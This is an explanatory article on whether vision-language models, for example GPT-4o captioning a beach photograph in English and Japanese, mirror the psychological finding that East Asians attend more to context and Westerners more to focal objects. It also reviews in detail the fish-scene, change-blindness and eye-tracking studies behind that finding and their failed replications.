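# Vision-language models and cultural differences in attention to central figures and background

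## The claim about culture and attention, and how a model describes an image

*Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two ways to describe one scene, object first and background first. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, described a photograph of a motorcycle parked near a beach, once in English and once in Japanese. The English description starts with the motorcycle and then turns to the background, a sandy beach with a few palm trees under a blue sky. The Japanese description starts with the beach, the sand and the palms, and then mentions a red and black motorcycle in the centre.

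One pair of captions is only an illustration, but it resembles a difference that psychologists have reported in people for about 25 years. They claim that North Americans attend more to the focal object of a picture, while East Asians attend more to the context. The focal object is the main figure, which is usually large, central or moving. The context is everything else, including the background and the relations between things. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Japanese and American participants described animated underwater scenes with fish. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It learns from pictures and sentences that people made, so it could have picked up the same difference, if the difference is real and appears in that material.

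### Analytic and holistic attention

In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) used "analytic" and "holistic" to describe whole styles of thinking. They defined analytic thought as detaching an object from its context, categorising it by its attributes, and explaining its behaviour by rules about that category. They defined holistic thought as attending to the field as a whole and explaining events by the relations between an object and its surroundings. Holistic thought also relies more on experience than on formal logic and accepts contradiction more readily.

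Attention is only one part of the difference between analytic and holistic thinking. *Culture and Attention* (2020), a review of the field, describes a narrower contrast between object-oriented and context-oriented focus, which pictures can test. Analytic attention concentrates on the focal object and its properties, while holistic attention takes in the whole scene, including the object, its context and the relations between them. A caption can at best provide evidence about this difference in attention, not about whether its writer reasons by categories or tolerates contradictions.

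The labels for the two populations are also imprecise. The psychologists usually use "East Asians" to mean people from China, Japan and Korea. "Westerners" can cover all of Europe and much of the English-speaking world, but Nisbett and colleagues note that most participants of European culture in these studies were Americans, who may differ more from East Asians than Europeans or Latin Americans do. Most participants were students.

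Nisbett and colleagues trace the difference to social life. People who live among many prescribed roles and obligations have to watch other people, and in their account this habit carries over to physical surroundings. People with fewer such ties can focus on an object and their own goals for it. Habits of attention then influence beliefs about the world, which influence ideas about what is worth knowing, and those ideas favour some ways of thinking over others. Their historical examples are ancient China and ancient Greece. Confucian ethics set out duties between ruler and subject or parent and child, while Greek cities valued personal agency and public debate. Aristotle explained a stone's fall by a property of the stone, whereas Chinese thinkers, on the same account, understood magnetism and the tides in terms of a field of forces. Nisbett and Masuda (2007), in *Culture and Point of View*,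 a reprint of a 2003 paper, add that child-rearing helps pass on the habit. An American mother might point out that a toy truck has nice wheels, while a Japanese mother might say that the wall says "ouch" when the truck hits it.

Nisbett and colleagues call their account of the origins speculation and write that nobody can yet know the exact processes that connect social organization to thought. *Cross-cultural differences in visual object and background processing in the infant brain* lists the visual environment and early social interaction as possible causes, alongside cultural history and individualism. *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns*, which compares Czech and Taiwanese students, adds wealth, literacy and means of subsistence, and describes the causes as uncertain. The claim about attention could be true even if the historical account about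 Greeks and Confucians were wrong.

Most of that explanation doesn't apply to models, because a model doesn't have to get along with a family or village. The visual environment could still matter. If Japanese streets contain more things, photographs of them do too, and a longer description of the background may then reflect the picture more than the person or model describing it.

### How a model turns an image into a caption

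Most current VLMs have three parts, which Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. Gemma 3, for example, a family of open models that Google DeepMind released in 2025, cuts each input image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). This makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches.

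The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch of sand also contains some information about the motorcycle beside it. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until a grid of 16 by 16 remains. Each of these 256 "visual tokens" stands for a square 56 pixels wide. A final projection converts them to the size of the word vectors in the base language model, the text-trained model to which the developers join the vision component. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises a similar design in the Qwen 2.5 VL models, explains that the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the vectors of any other token, next to those of the user's request.

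From there the model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. With $v$ for the visual tokens and $q$ for the request, the probability of a caption of $n$ tokens is

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},v,q).$$

Every token therefore depends on the picture, the request and what the model has already written, so a small preference at the first word can determine the order of the whole sentence. Once a caption has opened with "A motorcycle", the most likely continuations are about the motorcycle, and the beach comes later, after words such as "near" or "in the background".

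Two details of the design affect how to read a caption. First, small objects can be lost before the language model receives anything. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed square format can cause this in large or elongated images, and offers a remedy that processes such images in several crops. A caption may therefore omit a palm tree for reasons unrelated to style or culture. Second, a separate vision encoder of this kind receives only the image, so it produces the same vectors whether the request is in English or Japanese. When one such model writes two different captions for the motorcycle, the difference arises in the language model.

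The three-part design is common but not universal. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that has no separate encoder and projects raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model. The other sizes keep the encoder.

### Where culture could enter

A vision-language model could pick up habits of description at several points, beginning with its training images and the text that comes with them. Qwen (2025), the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* that it collected mostly Chinese and English image–text pairs from the web. Web images over-represent some places and subjects, and their captions favor what the writers thought worth mentioning. Captions can also shape the vision encoder. Gemma 3's encoder was trained with a variant of CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match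 images with their texts. Image features that the texts never mention help little with this matching.

A model has rewritten much of the caption text. Qwen used one of its earlier models to turn the web captions into fuller descriptions that cover attributes, spatial layout and context, with the original text as a guide. If Chinese and English writers differ in how much background they mention, this rewriting could remove that difference or replace it with the rewriting model's own tendencies.

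Less obviously, a model could in principle learn a Japanese way of opening a description from text alone, without training on any Japanese captions. The base language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it processes its first image, and from that text it learns how descriptions are usually written in each language. Qwen also kept text-only material in later training. A third of the roughly 1.2 million examples that taught the model to follow instructions contain no image or video.

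The instructions given to caption annotators can matter as much as who the annotators are. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) reports that annotators for the PixMo captions described each image aloud for at least 60 seconds and had seven questions to answer. Anyone who has to talk about a photo of a motorcycle for a minute will also mention the palm trees in the background. Instructions to models work the same way. *OmniCaptioner* (2025) includes one prompt for a short caption that highlights the main subject and another for a detailed caption that covers background, lighting and spatial arrangement. In any language, the first is a request for a description that is close to analytic, and the second for one that is more holistic.

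In the next stage, feedback training, developers have a model produce answers and reward the better ones. Qwen's developers included image captioning in this stage and rewarded helpfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate style. A person or a model has to judge what style is appropriate, and if that judge prefers captions that name the subject straight away, the preference could spread to every language.

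The prompt language is the one point on this list that a user controls. It is also the easiest for a researcher to study, because the same trained model can answer in two languages while everything else stays fixed. To study the other points from outside, researchers mostly have to compare different models, which differ in many ways at once. But changing the prompt language still changes both the grammar that the caption has to follow and the text from which the model learned to write in that language.

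### Four things called attention

When psychologists and computer scientists write that a person or a model "attends" to the background, they may mean several things. The most literal meaning is where the eyes point, which a camera can record. *The Cross‐Cultural Interplay of Visual Attention and Artistic Design in Comics* explains that the eye is drawn by bright or striking things and by the viewer's task, knowledge and goals. A second meaning is what people remember or notice. Researchers test memory by asking whether a picture is familiar, and noticing by altering a picture and waiting for someone to spot the change. People often miss large changes between two pictures shown in succession, a failure known as change blindness. A third meaning is what people mention when they describe a picture, which is what captions record.

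The fourth exists only in models. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has components called attention heads. For each token $i$, a head computes how much information to draw from each token $j$ that it can access:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head derives from the two tokens, and $d$ is the number of components in each vector. The weights for one token add up to 1. In a VLM, the heads process image and text tokens together (*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, 2026), so a researcher can measure what share of the weight falls on the patches that show the beach. This share can differ between heads and layers. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers with several heads each, so any summary figure depends on which heads and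 layers the researcher counts.

Evidence about what people look at is not automatically evidence about what they mention or remember. A person can look at the palm trees in a beach photograph for some time and leave them out of a description, because descriptions conventionally name the photograph's subject. The same person may mention the beach after hardly looking at it, because one glance is enough to recognize it. People may also look at an object for longer simply because it is unfamiliar, and they forget much of what they have looked at. *Not so different after all?*, a study of German and Chinese adults, accordingly treats memory and the allocation of attention as two processes.

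Descriptions are the hardest case because they depend on the speaker's language as well as the scene. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, argue that when different communities describe the same images, differences in content must come from language rather than perception. The psychologists have read descriptions as a sign of what people attended to. Settling that disagreement requires a measure besides descriptions, such as eye movements, from people looking at the same kind of picture.

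The gap is wider for models. A caption can mention a beach because "beach" is fairly likely to follow the words "a motorcycle parked near a", with little help from the image. *DEX-AR* (2026) starts from this mixture of textual and visual influences and proposes a way to trace a model's words back to parts of the image. A large attention weight on a patch of sand also does not establish that the model is using information about sand, because the patches have already exchanged information inside the encoder. Calling these weights "attention" is no reason to expect them to behave like human gaze.

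### Model judges

Studies of captions can involve tens of thousands of sentences in several languages, and paying people to read them all would be expensive. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that classifies or scores the output of another model. Sabir and colleagues gave GPT-4o five or six captions already labelled holistic or analytic and had it label the rest. Other judges compare two captions, as in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), where the judge is told to penalise objects that are not in the image and to ignore phrasing and length. It returns a reason and a verdict of A, B or a tie. Qwen's training also used judges to score answers against a reference, and those scores became rewards.

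A judge's labels depend heavily on its instructions. If it is told to ignore phrasing, it may well call the two motorcycle captions a tie, but if it is told to classify them by their opening element, it will put them in opposite classes. The label "holistic" can also mislead. Sabir and colleagues define a holistic description as text that emphasises the broader scene, but their judge sorted captions by whether they begin with the background, and a caption may begin with the beach and then spend five sentences on the motorcycle. The judge also has whatever tendencies it acquired from the kind of training described above, and in this study GPT-4o judged captions that GPT-4o had written. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing a sample of its labels with those of native speakers. Even if a judge passes this check, its labels show only what a model mentions and in what order, because they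 are based on the captions alone.

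## The fish scenes and altered pictures behind the claim

The fish experiment, which Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett published in 2001 as *Attending Holistically Versus Analytically*, tested both what people mention and what they remember. American and Japanese college students watched animated underwater scenes in which large fish swam past smaller animals, plants, rocks and bubbles. They then described the scenes from memory. According to *The "Michigan Fish" Task*, a University of Alberta page about the materials, there were eight scenes, each shown twice for 17 to 20 seconds, but Nisbett and Masuda report ten scenes.

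### What the students mentioned

Masuda and Nisbett counted a fish as focal if it was larger, faster and more brightly coloured than the other things in the scene. The "field", their word for the context, included the colour of the water, the floor of the scene and anything inert. They recorded whether the first sentence of each description was about a focal fish or the field, then counted all the statements of each kind. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) reused this scheme in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?* For example, "Red fish was swimming around" contains a colour, an object and a behaviour, all of which count towards the foreground. A Japanese sentence about fish swimming in blue water scores twice for the background ("blue" and "under the water") and twice for the foreground.

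American students were likely to begin with something like a trout swimming off to the left, while Japanese students were likely to begin with what looked like a stream, its green water and the rocks on the bottom. Japanese students opened with the field almost twice as often as Americans did. Americans described the field too, but Japanese students made 65% more observations about it over the whole description and mentioned almost twice as many relations between objects and the field.

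The descriptions alone can't reveal whether the Americans had overlooked the rocks or just left them out.

### A familiar fish on a new background

After describing the scenes, the students took a memory test. They saw still pictures of 45 objects from the scenes and 45 new ones, and judged whether they had seen each object before. The old objects appeared with their original background, a new background or no background.

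The background made no difference to the Americans' accuracy. The Japanese students made substantially more errors when a familiar fish appeared on a new background than on the original one. Masuda and Nisbett concluded that the Japanese students had "bound" the fish to its surroundings, remembering the two together.

The condition with no background complicates that conclusion. Nisbett and Masuda report that the Japanese students' accuracy with no background was significantly better than with a new one and not significantly worse than with the original. If they had depended on the original surroundings to recognise a fish, removing them should have lowered accuracy. Most of the harm therefore came from the wrong background rather than the loss of the original. The new background may have clashed with their memory of the scene, or it may simply have distracted them more than the Americans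 during the test. In both cases the Japanese students were more sensitive to context, but the result is good evidence of how they had watched the animations only if the new background clashed with their memory.

### Japanese grammar as an explanation

The two groups in the fish experiment differed in language as well as culture. Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, accept the data but attribute them to Japanese grammar. In a Japanese sentence, the main verb normally comes last, and modifiers come before the words they modify. A speaker who mentions both the pond and what the fish is doing will therefore usually mention the pond first. English lets the speaker start with the fish and add the pond afterwards. On this view, starting with the background is weak evidence about what the speaker found important.

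Tajima and Duffield went further and proposed that years of speaking this way could train people to pay attention to the surroundings even when they aren't speaking. They could test this with Mandarin, which puts verbs before objects, as English does, but puts modifiers first in noun phrases, as Japanese does. If a shared East Asian culture explains the fish result, Chinese speakers should resemble Japanese speakers. If grammar explains it, they should fall between the Japanese and English speakers, closer to the English.

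The researchers tested 43 Japanese speakers at Keio University, 33 English speakers at the University of Sheffield and 44 Chinese speakers at a language institute in Japan. Participants wrote about three scenes from children's books, explaining when, where and why the events took place, and then described three photographs. They then took two memory tests. In one, they picked out fragments of the pictures they had seen from among fragments of new pictures. In the other, they answered questions about details, such as whether a balloon was yellow or red.

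| Measure (group average) | Japanese | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story scenes with context before the main event (of 3) | 2.86 | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| Peripheral items mentioned in the photographs | 15.05 | 3.43 | 7.48 |
| Peripheral items per 100 central items | 213 | 83 | 112 |
| Fragments judged correctly (of 40) | 31.40 | 22.07 | 26.79 |
| Questions about details answered correctly (of 12) | 8.02 | 6.18 | 5.70 |

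The photographs are the strongest evidence against a single pattern shared across East Asia. Chinese participants mentioned fewer peripheral items than the English speakers, and far fewer than the Japanese participants. Part of that gap arose because the Chinese participants wrote less overall, but their ratio of peripheral to central items, which corrects for length, did not differ significantly from that of the English speakers.

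The results for the story scenes fit the grammatical account less well than Tajima and Duffield suggest. They expected the Chinese group to be closer to the English speakers on order of mention, but its average of 2.33 is closer to the Japanese average. The memory results are also hard to interpret. Guessing would give a score of about 20 out of 40 on the fragments and about 6 out of 12 on questions with two possible answers. The Chinese group scored close to these levels on both tests, and the English group did so on the questions. All the old fragments came from the edges of the pictures, so the test can't show whether Japanese participants remembered the periphery especially well or remembered more overall.

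A better way to isolate the effect of language is to keep the people the same and change the language they use, much as a researcher can change a model's prompt language. In a study by Chua and Nisbett, which Nisbett and Masuda report, Taiwanese students were randomly assigned to write in Mandarin or English. They wrote about events in their own lives and summarised stories and silent comedies. Compared with Americans, they wrote less about the central character relative to the others, and the language they wrote in made no difference. But this study was about characters in stories, not backgrounds in pictures, and it did not include Japanese, the language whose grammar is in dispute. Senzaki and colleagues cite other studies of bilinguals that found effects of both culture and language.

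### Altered pictures

*Culture and Change Blindness* (Masuda and Nisbett, 2006) examined how people notice changes in pictures. Earlier experiments, mostly with Americans, had found that people notice a change to a focal object sooner than a change to the background. Masuda and Nisbett expected this difference to be smaller among East Asians.

In the first of their three experiments, a picture appeared for 560 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 80 milliseconds and then an altered version of the picture. The cycle repeated until the participant pressed a key or a minute had passed. The 30 pairs of pictures showed airports, building sites, farms, harbours and towns, and each pair had a single change. Half of the changes affected a focal object, such as a bicycle wheel that vanished, and half affected the context, such as a cloud that changed shape. The participants were 30 American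 students and 36 students from China, Japan and Korea, all at the University of Michigan. Afterwards the two groups agreed closely about which objects were central. The Americans' choices matched the researchers' in 84% of cases, and the East Asians' choices did in 83%.

The other two experiments used pairs of 20-second animations with several changes at once. American students in Michigan and Japanese students in Kyoto could watch each pair four times, and after each viewing they wrote down the differences they found. The third experiment added a Japanese town and a Japanese farm to the earlier scenes.

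In all three experiments, the balance between focal and context changes differed between the groups. Statisticians call this an interaction. Its size can be expressed as partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation that the effect explains once other effects have been set aside. For a comparison like these, it follows from the reported test statistic $F$ and the error degrees of freedom $d$, which depend on the number of participants:

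$$\eta_p^2=\frac{F}{F+d}.$$

In the first experiment, $F$ was 3.96 and $d$ was 64, so the interaction explains about 6% of the variation. The last column of the table gives this share for each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Context changes | Focal changes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: flickering stills, timed key press | 30 American, 36 East Asian | East Asians faster (p < .05) | No difference | 6% |
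| 2: animations, written answers | 19 American, 18 Japanese | Japanese found more (p < .03) | Americans found slightly more (p between .05 and .10) | 21% |
| 3: animations with Japanese scenes added, written answers | 28 American, 32 Japanese | Japanese found more (p < .001) | Americans found more (p < .02) | 28% |

East Asians did better than Americans at spotting context changes in every experiment. Americans did clearly better at spotting focal changes only in the third experiment, and even there their advantage was slight and not statistically significant for the culturally neutral scenes, the airport and the building site. "East Asians notice more changes in the context" is therefore a safer summary than "Americans notice objects and East Asians notice backgrounds".

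Masuda and Nisbett took precautions against language differences in the written answers, but acknowledge that some may remain. Bilingual coders classified the answers, and a translator put a third of them into the other language so that people who spoke only that language could code them again. Masuda and Nisbett consider the first experiment better evidence that attention itself differs, because it measured reaction times. This is reasonable, but that experiment also produced the weakest result, with an interaction exactly at the conventional threshold of p = .05. Its groups were also poorly matched, since 20 of the 36 East Asians were graduate students, compared with 2 of the 30 Americans. The samples are small throughout, and a later study at several sites by Lacko et al. did not find the expected split between analytic Westerners and holistic Easterners.

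"Context" also covers more here than the scenery behind an object. Each pair of animations contained five changes to focal objects and six to the context. Only two of the six changed the background itself, such as the shape of a control tower. The other four changed where things were or how they moved, such as the speed of a bulldozer. Someone who watched only the bulldozer could still have noticed that it had slowed down. Counting such changes as context fits the theory, which is about relations as well as backgrounds, but it makes the result a poor guide to how much scenery a person will mention in a caption.

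### Streets and scenes

In the third experiment, both Americans and Japanese also found more focal changes in the American scenes than in the Japanese ones, and more context changes in the Japanese scenes. By the same formula, this scene effect explains about 69% of the variation, compared with 28% for the effect of the viewer's group. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the scene effect compares the same people's results across scenes.

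However, the researchers had drawn the scenes to differ in this way. The American ones had a few distinct objects against simple backgrounds, while the Japanese ones had many objects that were hard to separate from their surroundings. The changes also differed between scenes, so some may have been easier to spot. Students from both countries rated the scenes from 1 (strongly Japanese) to 7 (strongly American). The scenes meant to look American averaged 5.13, not far above the neutral ones at 4.32, while the Japanese scenes averaged 1.73.

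If real streets differ in the same way, people may acquire their habits of attention partly from where they live. For *Culture and the Physical Environment* (2006), Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda photographed the surroundings of randomly chosen schools, hotels and post offices in Japan and the United States, about 1,000 scenes in all. They matched places by size, pairing Tokyo with New York, Hikone with its sister city Ann Arbor, and the village of Torahime with Chelsea, Michigan. Students from both countries judged that the Japanese scenes had more objects, with less clear boundaries between them.

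The researchers also reduced each picture to a schematic outline and counted its edges to estimate the number of objects. By this measure, the Japanese scenes contained 32% more objects. The estimate is imperfect because a few power lines can add many edges, but the students' judgments support the same conclusion. Crowding does not obviously explain the difference, since Ann Arbor is much more densely populated than Hikone, and Nisbett and Masuda report a similar gap at all three city sizes.

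A second study tested whether looking at such streets changes what people notice. American and Japanese students looked at 95 of the Japanese photographs or 95 of the American ones and rated how much they liked each. They then looked for changes in the neutral animations, in what seemed to be an unrelated task. Nisbett and Miyamoto report in *The influence of culture* that students who had seen Japanese streets found more context changes than those who had seen American streets, whichever country they came from.

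The researchers could choose which streets a student saw but not which culture a student came from, so this result is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between nationalities. Busy streets could also change how people look at a scene without changing their values. The result therefore does not depend on what the blog post *Culture and Perception* calls the most surprising aspect of the theory, that broad social values somehow shape the way people look at a scene.

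The experiment shows only a short-term effect, though. Nisbett and Miyamoto note that priming, the influence of something recently seen on the next task, is usually thought to last a few minutes at most. The idea that years in a Japanese town produce a lasting habit is an extrapolation. Masuda and Nisbett don't think the environment is the whole explanation, because East Asians also attend more to context in tasks without scenery, such as explaining why events happen. The causation may also run in both directions, if people who like detailed surroundings build more of them. Researchers can separate the effect of the viewer's country from that of the country in the picture by having speakers of different languages caption the same photographs.

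### Watching and describing

The fish experiment recorded only what people said and recognised afterwards. Senzaki and colleagues used the underwater scenes again, with brighter and faster fish, and tracked viewers' eyes with a camera. They showed eight scenes of about 25 seconds each to students in Canada and Japan. In the first study, 35 European Canadians and 34 Japanese simply watched. Both groups looked far longer at the fish than at the background, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .15).

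In the second study, 31 European Canadian and 35 Japanese students learned before each scene that they would have to describe it in as much detail as possible for one minute. This time, the Canadians spent longer looking at the fish than the Japanese did, and less time looking at the background. The interaction between group and area was 23.5% by the same measure as above, compared with about 3% in plain viewing. Both groups still spent most of their time looking at the fish.

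Across the two studies, both groups looked more at the background when they had to describe the scene, but only the Japanese looked less at the fish. Because each study had different participants, the stronger test is whether the cultural difference depended on the task. It did, but only modestly, with an effect of 4.2%. This weakens the idea of a fixed cultural way of seeing, at least for scenes with very conspicuous objects. Senzaki and colleagues suggest that differences in tasks and pictures may also explain why separate eye-tracking studies have disagreed.

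The spoken descriptions resembled those from 2001. Canadians mentioned a focal fish in the first sentence for an average of 4.93 of the eight scenes, and Japanese students for 3.09. For the background, the averages were 2.74 and 4.57. This scoring partly addresses the objection about grammar, because a first sentence that mentions both the fish and the ocean earns one point for each, whichever comes first. But speakers may also describe only the setting in their first sentence because that is customary in their language, and the scoring does not remove that influence.

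Senzaki and colleagues concluded that constructing a narrative explains the cultural difference in gaze. In their statistical model, the link between culture and gaze falls from .49 to .18 when they account for the content of the descriptions. The students finished looking before they began to speak, so their words can't have directed their eyes, but a plan for what to say could have. The reverse model, in which gaze influences the description, also explains part of the difference, but less. Across all participants, people who looked relatively more at the background also talked relatively more about it, with a correlation of .61, but that figure combines two groups that differ on both measures. For separate counts within each group, the correlations were only about .26 to .35 and just one of the four was significant, so gaze predicts rather poorly what any particular person will mention.

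Senzaki and colleagues concede that they did not rule out language as the cause. A Japanese speaker may look at the rocks because a good description in Japanese will need to mention them, or because Japanese culture encourages attention to context in general. Research on children offers a hint but doesn't settle the question. In *The Communication of Culturally Dominant Modes of Attention from Parents to Children* (2016), Senzaki, Masuda and colleagues had Canadian and Japanese parents and children describe scenes together. The descriptions differed between the two countries for children aged 7 to 9, but not for those aged 4 to 6. Most children in the younger group's age range already use the basic word order of their language, so grammar alone doesn't easily explain why the difference appears later. However, older children may also give longer descriptions, which leave more room for the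 background.

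## Eye tracking and an 11-country test of the human finding

An eye tracker records where a person is looking many times a second, so it can show whether people who say little about a background also look at it less. The eye takes in detail during short pauses called fixations and jumps between them in movements called saccades. Researchers can measure how soon viewers reach the focal object, how often they fixate it, how long each fixation lasts, and how they divide their total viewing time between the object and the background. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same people, which explains part of the disagreement over culture and gaze.

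### One object on a background

Chua, Boland and Nisbett (2005), in *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception*, reported the difference that later researchers have tried to replicate. They recruited graduate students at the University of Michigan, matched by age and field of study, and analysed the eye movements of 21 European Americans and 24 Chinese. All the Chinese students were born in China and had taken their first degrees there. The students looked at each of 36 pictures for three seconds and rated how much they liked it. The researchers had edited the pictures so that each had one animal, vehicle or other object in front of a realistic, fairly complex background.

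The Americans' eyes reached the object 118 milliseconds sooner on average. The Chinese students made more fixations in total, and all the extra ones were on the background. By the same measure as in the change-detection experiments, this effect explains about 18% of the variation. Both groups made longer fixations on the object than on the background, but the difference was larger among the Americans.

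When a picture appeared, students in both groups happened to be looking at the object about a third of the time. From roughly 420 to 1,100 milliseconds, the Americans looked more at the object than at the background. The Chinese students did not look significantly more at the object than at the background at any point in the three seconds. People are mostly unaware of how their eyes move, so eye movements are less likely than spoken descriptions to follow conventions about what is worth mentioning.

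After a break of about ten minutes, the students took a recognition test similar to the one in the fish experiment. The Chinese students again had more trouble recognising familiar objects on new backgrounds. Chua and colleagues concluded that the difference in gaze probably underlies the difference in memory, but their data offer little support for this. They correlated six measures of gaze with how much a new background hurt each student's memory, within each group and across both. Only two of the 18 correlations were even marginally significant, and neither was easy to interpret. With 45 students, a correlation has to reach about .3 to be significant, so the researchers could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one.

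### Failed replications and the reply

Three later studies with American and Chinese viewers did not find the same difference. In the first, by Rayner and colleagues (2007), many of the scenes contained several objects of interest. *Culture Modulates Eye-Movements to Visual Novelty* (Goh, Tan and Park, 2009) reports that the groups hardly differed in their number of fixations on these scenes. For the subset with a single central object, the East Asians made more background fixations, which was closer to the original results. Rayner, Castelhano and Yang (2009) compared ordinary photographs with versions that contained something bizarre, and found no cultural difference for either.

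Evans, Rotello and colleagues (2009) came closest to repeating the original experiment. According to their abstract on the website Cognition and Culture, Americans and Chinese had similar eye movements, and both groups made more and longer fixations on the focal objects than on the context. New backgrounds harmed both groups' memory equally.

A new background can reduce people's recognition of old objects in two ways. It can make old objects harder to tell from new ones, and it can make people more likely to answer "new". In their memory analysis, Evans and colleagues separated the two effects by also looking at responses to objects that really were new. The new backgrounds had both effects, and neither was stronger in one group than in the other.

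According to *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention* (Ueda and Komiya, 2012), Boland, Chua and Nisbett replied to the 2007 study that the original scenes had only one object, so scenes with many objects may not produce the cultural difference. This is plausible for Rayner's first study, whose single-object scenes support it. But it doesn't explain the result of Evans and colleagues, who, according to Ueda and Komiya, used the original pictures and procedure.

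In the 2005 experiment, both groups made more fixations on the background than on the object, which Chua and colleagues attributed to the background's larger area. In the replication, Evans and colleagues found the reverse in both groups. If the pictures were the same, their content can't explain the difference. The two teams may have drawn the boundary between object and background differently. With a tight outline around a fighter jet, for example, a look at the edge of its wing can be counted as a look at the sky. Čeněk (2025), in *Cross-cultural similarities and differences in perception of tasks of varying complexity*, a thesis at Masaryk University in Brno, warns that such choices can affect these measures.

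The viewers' task may also matter. *Differences in Sequential Eye Movement Behavior between Taiwanese and American Viewers* (Lee, Greene and colleagues, 2016) suggests that local contrasts influence gaze more when people rate or just watch pictures, so results depend on the particular images. This fits what Senzaki and colleagues found when they reused the fish scenes: gaze differed only when students had to prepare a description. But differences in task can't explain why the same rating task produced a difference in 2005 and none in 2009.

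Living abroad is another possible factor. The Chinese viewers in these studies were students in the United States, and Lee and colleagues think it reasonable to expect them to look at scenes in a somewhat Western way. However, the Chinese group that did differ from Americans in 2005 was also studying in the United States.

### What viewers have just seen

Ueda and Komiya proposed that recent visual experience could explain the mixed results. They tested 32 Japanese students at Kyoto University with the street photographs that Miyamoto and colleagues had taken in Japan and the United States. Each student first looked at culturally neutral pictures, then at 120 street scenes from one country, chosen at random, and finally at more neutral pictures with more street scenes in between.

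The students' fixations were more spread out when they viewed Japanese streets than American ones. A student's fixations were on average 182 units from their centre in the Japanese condition and 148 in the American one. Part of this effect persisted afterwards. On new neutral pictures with a single object, the spread rose from 120 to 148 among students who had seen Japanese streets and stayed about the same among those who had seen American streets (132 before, 129 after). On new pictures with several objects, the spread rose in both conditions.

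The result for the number of fixations on the object was less clear. Among students who saw Japanese streets, the number fell from 3.36 to 2.90 per picture, but only for pictures they had already seen at the start. Among those who saw American streets, it rose from 2.96 to 3.02. The two groups ended up close together, and some of the drop may have come from an unusually high starting value in the Japanese-street group.

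Like the earlier experiment with these photographs, this one shows a short-term effect of scenery. It doesn't show that scenery caused the disagreement between the eye-tracking studies, which have no record of what their participants had been looking at. All the participants in this experiment were Japanese, so it can't show whether Americans would respond the same way.

### Different measures, different answers

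Goh and colleagues tested people in their home countries, with the same type of eye tracker and the same supervising experimenter. They recruited 16 white American students in Illinois and 15 Chinese Singaporean students. Pictures of an object in a scene appeared in groups of four, for 1.5 seconds each. From one picture to the next, the object changed, the background changed, both did or neither did.

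The American students made longer fixations than the Singaporeans on both the object and the background (221 milliseconds against 152 for the background). The Singaporeans moved their eyes between object and background more often (8.0% of their eye movements against 3.9% of the Americans'), and the Americans more often stayed within the object (69.1% against 59.5%). Goh and colleagues interpret this as the Singaporeans attending to both object and context rather than preferring the background. It could also mean that the Singaporeans scanned everything faster.

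*Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns* (2020) compared Czech and Taiwanese students, using more people and more pictures. Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka showed 60 photographs, half with one focal object and half with two, for four seconds each, and analysed the gaze of 58 students from each country. The table gives their results for the photographs with one object. The fixation lengths are the average total time on the object divided by the average number of fixations.

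| Measure | Chua and colleagues: Americans and Chinese | Goh and colleagues: Americans and Singaporeans | Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka: Czechs and Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the object | Americans 118 ms sooner | Not reported | No difference in how often it came first |
| Number of fixations on the object | Similar | No overall difference | Czechs more (8.2 against 6.8) |
| Number of fixations on the background | Chinese more | No difference | No difference (4.6 each) |
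| Length of one fixation on the object | Americans longer | Americans longer (254 against 170 ms) | Taiwanese longer (about 298 against 238 ms) |
| Total time on the background | Chinese larger share | Not reported | Taiwanese longer (1,218 against 966 ms) |

Only the total time on the background supports the original claim in both studies that reported it. The results for fixation length conflict. The Western group made longer fixations on the object in the first two comparisons, which Goh and colleagues interpreted as extracting more detail from it, but the East Asian group did so in the third. A theory that treats both patterns as evidence of analytic attention in the West would be hard to refute. The Czech and Taiwanese laboratories used different eye trackers and screens, which could affect how a recording is divided into separate fixations but probably have less effect on total time.

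To compare results across studies, it helps to express a gap between two groups in units of the usual spread among people. Hedges' $g$ does this:

$$g\approx\frac{M_1-M_2}{s},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the group averages and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. For time on the background, the gap between Taiwanese and Czech students was 0.90 with one focal object and 1.28 with two. By convention both are large. However, the two groups spent about the same time on the objects themselves, and both looked at them far longer than at the background. The Taiwanese students spent 38% of their recorded fixation time on the background in the one-object pictures, and the Czechs spent 33%.

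The cultural difference was larger with two objects, which also weakens the reply to Rayner. However, a busy street scene contains more than two objects.

### Beyond Americans and Chinese

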